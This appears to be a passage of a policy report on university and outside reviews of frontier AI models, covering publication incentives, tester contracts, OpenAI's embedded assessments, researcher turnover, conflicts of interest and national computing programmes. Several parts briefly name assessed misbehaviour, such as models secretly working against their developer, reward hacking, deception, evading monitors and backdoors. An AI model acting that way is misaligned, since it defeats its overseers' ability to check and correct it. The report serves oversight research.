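If a university group repeats a developer's hacking test on a new model and gets the same score, a regulator would find the result useful, but a referee would see an old method and an expected result. A failed attack on a model's safeguards is even harder to publish, and referees can reasonably doubt it because the attackers may not have tried hard enough. The model may also be several releases out of date by the time the paper appears.

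A paper is much easier to publish if its score for a model differs from the developer's. But the published record becomes misleading if it includes only surprising results. When 20 groups independently test a safe model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only the groups with alarms publish, readers won't learn that the others found nothing.

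There is little direct evidence on how conferences treat repeated tests of AI models. The closest comes from research on how people learn computing. Researchers who answered the survey in *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026) suggested funding, awards and special conference tracks to encourage replication. One called the shortage of replications "a system issue related to incentives". People who answer a survey about replication probably care about it more than most, so their answers are better evidence of the obstacles than of what the whole field wants.

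### Where evaluation papers can appear

Evaluation work has gained better outlets in recent years. NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021, which gives the builders of a new test a prestigious place to publish. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asks referees whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some readers would be interested. It doesn't require novelty and accepts papers all year round, so it suits a careful repeat of someone else's test. A hiring committee may still prefer a paper from a leading conference.

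*Position* (2025) proposes that machine-learning conferences add a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Researchers could use it to publish faults they find in a benchmark or evidence that a safeguard works less well than its developer claimed. A group that confirmed the developer's result would still need to publish elsewhere.

For now, the most practical solution is to make routine tests part of a larger project, as the Princeton leaderboard did. A report on one model's web-browsing score would have interested few referees, but the full comparison, with its software and its study of the logs, made a substantial paper. However, the first model's results can go unpublished for months while the group tests the others, unless it posts each score online as it comes in.

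Testing every new release the same way still earns little academic credit by itself, although regulators and customers need such tests to see how models change.

### What testers agree to before a release

Testing before release can produce more surprising results, but the tester usually has to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts. Testers may use their results in academic papers and other non-commercial research, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the draft for confidential information and factual accuracy and approved it in writing.

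The contracts define confidential information very broadly, to include the terms of the contract, unreleased models, everything those models produce and any work the tester creates by using them. A model no longer counts as unreleased once the public can use it, so some of the results stop being confidential at launch. But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of a model, so if a group tests an early checkpoint and the public gets a later one, the results can remain confidential. This could easily happen, since METR's test of GPT-4.5 used an earlier checkpoint.

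One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy for most information after two years but protects trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. Another exempts information that the tester can show it already had. A university group should therefore publish its method, or at least post a dated preprint, before signing anything. It could then show that the method was its own, and it would need OpenAI's approval only for the results from the unreleased model.

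Testers do publish under these terms. METR and Irregular released reports on GPT-5, and Apollo Research released one on o1, all after OpenAI's review. But outsiders can't tell from the reports whether a tester removed a finding or softened a sentence to get approval.

OpenAI also asks outsiders to review its methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it fine-tuned the model for harmful tasks to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the method and results, and OpenAI changed its process in response. It recorded the recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected others. Academics are well suited to this work because it resembles refereeing a journal article. They also get about as little credit for it as referees do, because the review is recorded in the developer's paper rather than their own.

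### What universities and export rules allow

American research universities generally refuse contracts that let a sponsor veto publication. They usually let the sponsor review a paper before publication, often for 30 to 90 days, to remove its own confidential data or apply for a patent.

Stanford University's policy on openness in research goes into more detail. With some exceptions, it bars research that requires secrecy, and a project can fall under the ban in three ways:

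- Part of the agreement that sets up the project can't be made public.
- The sponsor may hold back publication for longer than it needs to check for its own confidential information.
- The project depends so heavily on confidential data that a member without access couldn't take a full part in it.

The 2025 OpenAI terms would probably fail the first two tests, because the contract is confidential and the published excerpts set no deadline for approval. A deep review of a model's training would probably fail the third as well. A university could negotiate different terms or grant an exception, but probably not within a testing window of a week or two.

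Professors can sometimes avoid the problem by working as private consultants. They then sign as individuals and normally can't use the university's laboratories or give the work to their students. This may help explain why academics mostly join pre-release testing as individual experts.

Export rules give American universities another reason to protect their freedom to publish. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a researcher may need a licence to send controlled technology abroad or to share it with a foreign citizen inside the United States. The regulations exempt technology and software that result from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or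 national security reasons.

A sponsor may still read a draft to protect patent rights, as long as this delays publication only temporarily, and to check that the researchers haven't accidentally revealed proprietary information it gave them. But a group that lets a sponsor approve or reject the whole paper could lose the exemption until that restriction ends. The exemption also doesn't cover controlled technology that a company supplies for the research.

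A group that loses the exemption doesn't automatically need a licence, because the regulations control only certain kinds of technology. New software for breaking into computers is much more likely to require one than a study of whether chatbots flatter their users. But a university would have to check, and a laboratory with several foreign doctoral students might decide that the review isn't worth the trouble.

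### OpenAI's embedded assessments

The embedded assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November give outsiders more access and somewhat more freedom to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names Transluce as the fourth assessor, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and none of the four assessors is a university.

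Each assessor's access depends on its task. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement, this access can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The table shows the four assignments.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess |
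| Goodfire | Model internals, to help monitor and correct training | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with a test of its monitors planned | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) | One report, which covers released models only |

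Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The other three assignments are closer to independent reviews. METR, for example, sets its own priorities within the training run it examines.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of who decides what the public will learn. It describes six weeks of on-site work starting in early December. Transluce staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with unedited chains of thought, selected internal tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and pays for the computing, but Transluce takes no fee.

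Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the text before release and can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about redactions. Transluce can tell the public if the restrictions seriously affected its conclusions.

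Apollo's terms are similar, but they also cover what OpenAI's employees tell Apollo's assessors. Apollo can publish what it learns from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

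Critics have focused on the assessors' access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

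Apollo and OpenAI already disagree about the scope of their pilot. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed it. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo may therefore be unable to answer its main questions. The public did hear about the disagreement, which might have stayed secret under a contract like those from 2025.

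### How the terms compare with the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter two months before OpenAI announced the pilots, so the standard it sets was not tailored to the pilots. The table compares the letter's main conditions with what OpenAI and the assessors have disclosed.

| Condition in the letter | The OpenAI pilots |
|---|---|
| Evaluators keep full editorial control | Transluce has editorial control, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |
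| Redactions last for a limited time and protect only intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety | Transluce's terms also allow the removal of "other non-public information", and its announcement mentions no time limit |
| Evaluators can speak to the company's board promptly and without filtering | Transluce can go to the board committee directly and gives it the unredacted report |
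| Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who assess risks | Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo can speak freely only to approved staff |
| Evaluators can publish how they worked and on what terms | Apollo and Transluce can both explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

The pilots come closest to meeting the letter's standards on openness about their terms and, at least for Transluce, on access to the board. They fall furthest short on access to information and on redactions. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, and two other Transluce leaders had signed the letter in a personal capacity. They may have judged a limited assessment better than none. Transluce plans a broader one in early 2027.

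The letter's time limit on redactions would be especially useful to universities, because a doctoral student can plan around a six-month delay but not around a redaction that may be permanent. The AI Evaluator Forum also asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that continues when an evaluator criticises a company. Both matter to university groups that depend on companies for money or access.

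### What each compromise costs a doctoral student

Delaying publication is the simplest way to protect both the developer and the public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, would give developers time to fix problems before a report comes out. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce generally tells the developer first when it finds a security flaw in a public system, and waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to a longer delay and the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw.

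A 60-day wait before publication can make a student miss a conference deadline. Suppose a student finishes a study on 1 April and tells the developer the same day. The 60 days end on 31 May, 16 days after a deadline like that of NeurIPS 2025. If the agreement also forbids showing the paper to referees, the student may have to wait until the autumn for the next suitable conference. The OpenAI contract excerpts require approval before "any publication or disclosure", which would probably include sending a paper to a conference. A student can avoid this delay by telling the developer as soon as the flaw is clear, well before the deadline.

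Transluce decides case by case whether to warn a developer before publishing findings about behaviour such as flattery or manipulation, since there may be no quick fix and users may benefit from knowing at once. This is a good rule for universities too, because it keeps delays for flaws that an attacker could exploit, and most studies of a model's behaviour could come out immediately.

A group can also publish its method and overall results but leave out the dangerous details. Transluce may withhold instructions for making weapons. It may also withhold some of the text strings used in an attack so that it can later check whether the developer has fixed the flaw. A student loses less time this way than through a long delay, but the paper is harder to check. Respondents in the computing education survey wanted conferences to require authors to share their code and data, and a strict rule could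 exclude a paper on weapons or hacking that responsibly leaves out details.

The student could instead demonstrate the method on a harmless task and an open-weight model, release all the code for that part, and report only a success rate for the frontier model. Referees could then check the method fully, although they would have to trust the student on the result that matters most to a safety review.

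A public summary with a confidential annex suits the deepest reviews, because reviewers can use secret evidence and still tell the public their conclusion. Transluce's report to the board committee works roughly like this. This format is the worst of the three compromises for a doctoral student, because other researchers can't cite the annex, a hiring committee can't read it, and thesis examiners might have to sign a non-disclosure agreement before judging the work. Under terms like Transluce's, a student who spent four months on a model that OpenAI never released couldn't include any results about it in the thesis.

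A senior professor with a permanent job, or an employee whose contract doesn't depend on publications, could accept that loss much more easily. A student who joins such a review needs a second project that is certain to be publishable, such as a study of an open-weight model with the same method. The group should agree on this before the student signs anything, because the developer has little reason to renegotiate once work has begun.

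## How does industry's pull on people and funding affect university reviewers?

Doctoral students do much of the hands-on work in a university research group, and about two thirds of new AI PhDs take jobs in industry. Companies also recruit professors, and they fund or work with some of the academics who stay. A group that reviews frontier models could therefore lose skilled people to the companies whose models it tests, and become less independent of those companies.

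### Where AI graduates go

The best figures come from the Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey of North American computing departments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses it to track new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. In 2024, the latest year covered, 62.75% went into industry, 31.59% into academia and 1.96% into government. The rest were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. The table excludes them, so its percentages are shares of the graduates who entered one of the three sectors. The last row covers every computing subject at American universities.

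| New PhDs | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2020 | 153 (70%) | 61 (28%) | 5 (2%) |
| AI, 2022 | 280 (77%) | 79 (22%) | 3 (1%) |
| AI, 2024 | 288 (65%) | 145 (33%) | 9 (2%) |
| All computing, 2025 | 935 (64%) | 488 (33%) | 44 (3%) |

Articles about AI talent often say that 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry. Houssard takes this figure from a 2023 Science article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. The figure matches the survey's count for 2020, so it probably describes people who graduated six years ago. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) gives the same figure for 2023, when the share happened to be similar.

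Between 2022 and 2024, the number of AI PhDs entering industry hardly changed, while the number entering academia nearly doubled. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a brain drain, but it may be too early to conclude that. At 63 computing departments that answered the survey every year, industry's share of new PhDs fell to 54.8% in 2024 but rose back to 61.4% in 2025. First academic jobs are also often temporary research posts, and the people in them may leave for a company two years later.

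The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that the number of new computer science students fell in 2025 by 12.9% for bachelor's degrees, 10.3% for master's degrees and 15% for doctorates at departments that answer the survey every year. The association expects the doctoral decline to reduce the number of new PhDs in the early 2030s. Until then universities have plenty of students, since total doctoral enrolment reached a record in 2025.

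### Professors who leave

Professors seem to leave for companies less often than headlines suggest. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, 109 departments reported losing 267 academics in 2025. Of these, 105 retired, 101 moved to other universities, and only 20 (7.5%) took non-academic jobs. Universities have more trouble attracting people. They failed to fill 85 of 388 assistant professorships, and the most common reason posts at all levels went unfilled was that candidates turned down offers.

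These figures cover all of computing and predate the 2026 departures. Stanford's Sanmi Koyejo and the University of Illinois's Bo Li both joined Meta in July, according to 张's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Both had helped write DecodingTrust, a 2023 test of whether language models are biased, leak private data or are vulnerable to attacks, so universities lost two people with experience of reviewing models. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor, expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there, because it is hard to give up a company's computing power and return to students with very little equipment. The survey may not count people on leave as losses.

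Companies are also hiring well beyond computer science. Tiku (2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*) reports that Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors between May and July, and that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning his field's top prize. A rough count by The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies (cited in 爱范儿, *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学*, 2026). That is a tiny share of all professors, but it weakens one argument for university reviewers, that only universities have experts in so many fields.

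Pay explains part of industry's pull. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American census records of their jobs and earnings. In 2021 the top 1% earned about $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. This gap of about $1.5 million was five times as large as in 2001. Average pay differed much less. Between 2011 and 2021, men earned about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, and women about $113,000 and $77,000. A university therefore can't outbid a company for a top researcher, but it might keep a good test engineer by paying tens of thousands of dollars more a year.

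Top pay has risen a lot since then. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Schneier, 2026) mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher.

Young researchers are the most likely to leave for industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of AI academics under 40 who left each year rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021, and that about 70% of all leavers were still in industry five years later. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found that having a paper accepted at a leading AI conference raised a researcher's chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points, compared with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Research groups may therefore find it harder to keep a student who writes a successful evaluation paper.

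### What a review loses when people leave

University groups would lose people even if companies hired nobody, because students graduate. A group of five students on five-year doctorates loses one a year this way. At an annual exit rate of 6.6%, the group would lose someone to a job outside academia about every three years, and some of those people would have been graduating anyway. Industry probably does more harm by hiring graduates who would otherwise have stayed for a few years and trained their successors than by hiring students before they finish.

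Turnover is a bigger problem for reviews than for most research because a model's score depends partly on the tester's skill. AISI's best scaffolding, for example, raised the success rate on one set of programming problems by almost 40%. Suppose a student who has learned to get the most out of AI agents measures a model's hacking score at 42% and then graduates. A less experienced successor tests a slightly stronger model and gets 35%. The new model looks safer only because its tester was less skilled.

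Much of what the first student knew would never have appeared in a paper. This might include how long to let an agent run, which error messages mean a server has crashed, and which tasks have a faulty grader. A group can protect itself by asking each new tester to repeat an old test before starting on a new model. If the new tester can't reproduce the 42%, something is probably wrong with the set-up. The check costs extra and works only if the old model is still available, so an open-weight model is the safest choice.

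### Graduates who review models elsewhere

A graduate who leaves academia for a government institute or a non-profit evaluator still adds to the capacity for outside review, and may do more of it there than in an academic post. On this view, universities contribute mainly by training reviewers. Jacob Steinhardt followed this route from Berkeley to Transluce, and Zou and Kolter took their work on attacks from Carnegie Mellon to Gray Swan.

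There is little evidence of how many others do the same. Only nine new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada entered government in 2024, and the figures don't show whether any of them went to review AI models. Even a few would be valuable, since METR's deepest assessment of Anthropic needed only a small team. Moves to non-profits are harder to trace because the Taulbee tables have no separate category for them. Akcigit and colleagues count every job outside higher education as industry, so a researcher who moved to METR would count as a loss to industry in their data.

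Most graduates who go into industry won't become outside reviewers. Some will work on safety inside a developer, where they can improve the company's own tests but can no longer check them independently. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. Training new reviewers also depends on professors staying at universities.

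### AI agents as extra staff

AI agents could do some of the work that small groups lack the staff for. In AISI's hacking tests, frontier models completed software tasks that take a skilled person many hours. Setting up a benchmark is similar work, so an agent that can work for hours without help should be able to do much of it, including repairs when the software changes. The group also keeps the instructions written for an agent when a student leaves, which makes turnover less of a problem.

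Reading transcripts may be an even better use of agents. The large hacking test budgeted earlier has 1,065 runs. If a person needs 20 minutes per transcript, reading them all takes 355 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work. If an agent reads them first and marks 5% as suspicious, a person has only 53 to check, which takes about 18 hours.

The group also needs to know what the agent missed, so it could read 100 of the unmarked transcripts, chosen at random. If none contains a problem, the share of unmarked transcripts that do is probably below 3%, because a higher share would have produced at least one in the sample more than 95% of the time. Up to 30 of the remaining transcripts could still contain something important. But the total reading time is only 51 hours, so one person could finish in less than two weeks instead of nine.

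A group's choice of agent affects its independence. If a group uses Claude to grade a test of Claude, any blind spot the model has could affect both the test and the grading. A model from another developer, or an open-weight model, would be a better choice, with people checking some of its grades. Agents also cost money to run, so a group that uses them to make up for a lack of staff may run short of money if it lacks API credit.

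Experts still have to decide whether a test measures the intended danger and whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability. They also have to recognise plausible but wrong answers, as the plant specialists did in Anthropic's crop disease exercise. If agents take over most of the engineering, this work will make up more of a reviewer's job. That would favour universities, which have many plant scientists and virologists but few spare engineers.

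### What ties do AI academics have to companies?

Company grants pay for a fairly small part of AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that 9% of papers at leading AI conferences had industry funding in 2022, up from 0.6% in 1998. Governments and non-profits remained the main supporters. Papers funded by the largest technology companies receive more citations, so the companies' influence is probably greater than 9% suggests.

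Besides grants, academics can have ties to industry through second jobs, internships and free API credits. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of AI academics held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. The true figures are probably higher, because the data leave out most consulting. Internships and API credits are even harder to trace, and there seem to be no good counts of either.

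Research on social media shows how many industry ties can go undisclosed. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from one of them or written a paper with their staff. It found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% revealed a tie to readers. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had one. Many of these ties are weak, since a single paper with a Google employee counts. But the search must also have missed a lot, because public records revealed company funding in only about 14% of the years for which journal editors' own CVs listed it.

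Company ties were also unusually common in studies of why people share misinformation and rare in studies of how platforms themselves work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't show that the money caused this, because companies may support people who already study convenient subjects. A similar pattern in AI could mean many studies of malicious users and few of developers' own decisions. Houssard found that academics who wrote papers with company researchers tended to shift toward the kinds of questions companies study, although purely academic teams still produced most of the papers.

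It is unknown whether industry ties change the findings of AI reviews. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite studies from many other fields in which the results of industry-linked research tended to suit the industry. This can happen without dishonesty if companies keep funding scientists whose methods tend to produce results the companies like. A fair test for frontier models would compare reviews of the same model by groups with and without ties, but there are probably too few such reviews yet.

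### Bak-Coleman's criticism of non-profit evaluators

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November 2026), Bak-Coleman, who was also lead author on the social media study, examines the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, whose open letter asked developers to use independent evaluators. He argues that many of them belong to one network, in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities are connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

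Bak-Coleman's main example is Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight. Hedley used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, then worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and at a charity linked to effective altruism. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, previously advised Transluce. Bak-Coleman doubts that anyone would call the evaluators independent if the same arrangement involved oil companies instead of AI companies.

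Bak-Coleman borrows his standard from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, where the test is whether a reasonable outsider who saw every conflict in full would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure still affects public trust, whatever the individuals intend.

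Bak-Coleman's argument about appearances is serious, but he doesn't identify a review that these ties distorted. METR has published findings unfavourable to Anthropic, including the judgement that a risk report didn't support its own conclusion. That is some evidence against strong bias, though nobody knows what a reviewer with no ties would have written. Bak-Coleman made his chart of connections with a lot of help from AI and asks readers to report errors, so individual links need checking before anyone relies on them.

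Universities would have trouble passing the same test. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic helped Berkeley researchers write ExploitGym, which both companies now use to judge how dangerous their models are. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 while remaining a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and his company, Gray Swan, tests OpenAI's models. Universities also take money from the donors Bak-Coleman worries about, and Bak-Coleman describes the Georgetown centre as academia funded by effective altruists. If AI academics resemble those who study social media, about half of their prominent papers will have company ties, and most of those ties will not be disclosed to readers.

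The main advantage of universities is the number of people to choose from. In the social media study, ties were concentrated in a small group of scientists who had long company relationships and appeared on many papers, so only 21% of individual authors had one. An independent reviewer could come from the other 79%. But authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had ties, so the most experienced candidates may be the least independent. One solution is to have people without ties lead the review and sign its conclusions, while experienced colleagues with ties give technical advice that the report discloses.

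### Tenure and disclosure

Tenure is the strongest protection universities can offer. A tenured professor can publish a damaging review without fear of losing the job, even if the developer then cancels a grant or the group's free credits. Employees of a non-profit usually lack that security. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) connects academic independence to tenure and academic freedom, and calls for universities to act as evaluators and a counterweight to private interests.

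Many academics don't have the protection of tenure. Only 31.8% of American faculty held full-time tenured or tenure-track posts in autumn 2023, compared with 53.1% in 1987, according to the AAUP, an association of professors. Some of those are still waiting for a tenure decision. The students and temporary researchers who run most of the tests have even less security. Even a tenured professor can't review a model after losing access to it.

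Disclosure rules are easier to introduce, but they work only if people follow them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that most scientists know they should report payments and shareholdings but disagree on whether to mention past funding, special access to data or joint work. It suggests that journals ask authors about conflicts of interest more than once, audit old papers and retract those that hide a conflict.

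The disclosure form published with *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) is a good model for reviewers. It covers free computing and model access as well as grants, past jobs, shares and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models. Authors must disclose these ties even if they think the ties didn't affect the work. The paper's answer includes who paid for about $70 of API use. A similar form for reviews would take almost no effort and would reveal free computing and model access, one of the most common favours a developer can do for a university group.

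Even this form wouldn't reveal that a student hopes to work for the company under review. About two thirds of new AI PhDs go into industry, so many students who test a frontier model will soon apply for jobs at its developer or a close rival. A group could ask its members to say when they begin talking to a developer about a job, and move them to another company's model until the talks end.

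## How far do national computing programmes close the gap?

National computing programmes give researchers access to machines that their universities can't afford. They help most with open-weight models, which a group can run on public GPUs. They offer only a little credit for using closed models, and their rules are poorly suited to confidential testing before release.

### The American programme

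The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR mostly gives out time on machines that federal agencies already pay for, plus computing, API credit and software from companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR connected about 900 research teams and educators with these resources in its first two and a half years.

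*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five federally supported systems with a total of 1,360 H100-generation GPUs, and others with several hundred older A100s. Some of these machines also serve scientists outside NAIRR. Voltage Park, a cloud company, promised NSF a million H100-hours, about as much as 114 of these chips can deliver in a year. But donors can also stop giving, and by January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

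In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center in collaboration with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The new center will run a single national website for applications, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, and train and support users. At $7 million a year, the award pays mainly for staff and services, not GPUs. The supercomputing facility that the Texas center is building for all fields of science has about $457 million in funding (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). The Operations Center could therefore make NAIRR faster and easier to use, but the amount of computing depends on other budgets and on donations.

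### How a group gets an allocation

An allocation is a fixed amount of GPU time, API credit or some other resource. NAIRR offers four types of project.

| Project | What it provides | Length | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | A capped amount of one resource, for trying out methods | Up to 3 months | Within 2 weeks |
| Research | GPU time, credit or both | Up to 12 months | Within 3 months |
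| Classroom | Resources for a course | Depends on the course | Similar to research |
| Deep partnership | Close work with one company | Set by the company | Set by the company |

For a research project, the group must write a proposal of up to three pages in which it explains the goal, calculates how much computing the work needs and shows that the team can start at once. NAIRR accepts proposals at any time and sends each month's batch out for review around the 15th, with at least two reviewers per proposal. A committee then matches the successful projects with machines and may grant less computing than the group requested. Setting up accounts takes another one to three weeks. The group submits brief progress reports during the project and a final report at the end, and it has to share its results openly.

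A group that applied on the day a model came out could therefore wait almost four months to test it. At its recent rate of one release every six weeks, Anthropic would have released two more models by then. A start-up project would be ready in three to five weeks, which is quick enough for a first study of a released model but too slow for most pre-release testing windows. NAIRR may have become slower as demand grew. In May 2024, the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) told applicants to expect a decision by the end of the month in which they applied. Three months is the limit for a decision, though, and many groups may hear sooner.

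Requests to NAIRR are much more likely to succeed than ordinary grant proposals. By April 2025 it had received over 600 requests and approved 350 projects, or at most 58%, whereas NSF funded 19% of grant proposals that fiscal year. But an allocation doesn't cover salaries, and the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says it expects applicants to have funding for the research already, whether from a grant or another source.

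### What an allocation would buy

In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) present two requests to applicants as excellent examples. One is for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus time on another kind of chip, to train and compare models. The other is for $16,000 in OpenAI credit for a service that answers the public's questions about scientific data. A reviewer could reasonably request either amount, though neither project is a review and the average award may be larger or smaller.

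The table converts these GPU-hours into model tests, using the earlier figures for GPU-hours per test. It assumes that the GPU-hours are on A100s and that an H100 is twice as fast, based on the estimate in the first request.

| Allocation | Use | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 in API credit | Hacking test with a limit of 50 million tokens per run ($15,975) | 1 model |
| $16,000 in API credit | Hacking test with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run ($3,195) | 5 models |
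| $16,000 in API credit | Study of whether models notice tests ($2,627) | 6 studies |
| 50,000 A100-hours | *InferenceBench*, where agents speed up a small model | About 1,000 agents, with API fees extra |
| 50,000 A100-hours | Running an open-weight model with a trillion weights on 16 chips | 130 days |

The credit would pay for only one thorough hacking test of one closed model. The GPU time, worth about $62,500 at the rental price quoted earlier, would cover more testing because a group running an open-weight model pays nothing per token. The large hacking test uses about 9 billion tokens, so the 16 chips would have to process 800 tokens a second to finish it in 130 days. A well-configured machine of this size could probably process several times that, because it can reuse earlier computation when an agent rereads text. One allocation might cover large tests of several open-weight models,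 including the trial runs.

### How many projects test models for safety?

Reviewing models is a legitimate use of NAIRR. The programme's examples include "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust". The May 2024 call listed AI safety as a research area. The list for 2025 and 2026 instead includes "interpretability, security and trust", which still allows most review work.

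Few of the projects that NAIRR and its users publicise are reviews of AI models, though. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) lists eight projects with links to the University of Utah, two of which test language models. One measures the accuracy, robustness and bias of compressed models, and the other looks for misalignment. The rest include a model for diagnosing blood disorders and a project on AI education.

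Together with the Utah projects, those that Antypas and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* single out make 15 different projects. Four of them examine weaknesses in AI models, and the two of these outside Utah study how to remove backdoors and whether an attacker could make a coding assistant insert malicious code. Four out of 15 is 27%, but that share may not hold for the whole programme, because NSF chose its examples for publicity and Utah is only one university. A rough guess is that between a tenth and a quarter of all the programme's projects examine such weaknesses.

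None of the four appears to be a review of a new frontier model, but NSF counts over 800 research projects since 2024. If a tenth of them test models for safety, then 80 projects have given academics some practice at it, and those academics are obvious candidates to be reviewers.

### Who uses national computing

Most users of American national computing work at a small number of universities. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. There are about 150 such universities, while NSF's general computing programme has served more than 2,000 institutions. These figures cover all sciences and end before NAIRR began, so NAIRR's users may be more widely spread.

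Some of this concentration is harmless, since research-intensive universities also employ most of the people who could review a frontier model. But a virologist or a specialist in water systems at a smaller university may have nobody nearby who knows how to apply for GPU time or set up the software. Researchers at a 2024 NSF workshop complained that many colleagues had never heard of the national machines or didn't think they were worth the effort of learning (Gil and Jha, 2024, *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*). Many groups ran their own small clusters instead, with doctoral students replacing failed machines and updating software.

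NSF's newest attempt to close the gap is a $100 million programme of regional hubs, launched in August 2026. It will fund up to ten partnerships of universities, state and local governments, companies and charities, which would average $10 million each if all ten are funded. Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that NSF's money will go to coordination, training and teaching. The partners have to find most of the money for computers themselves.

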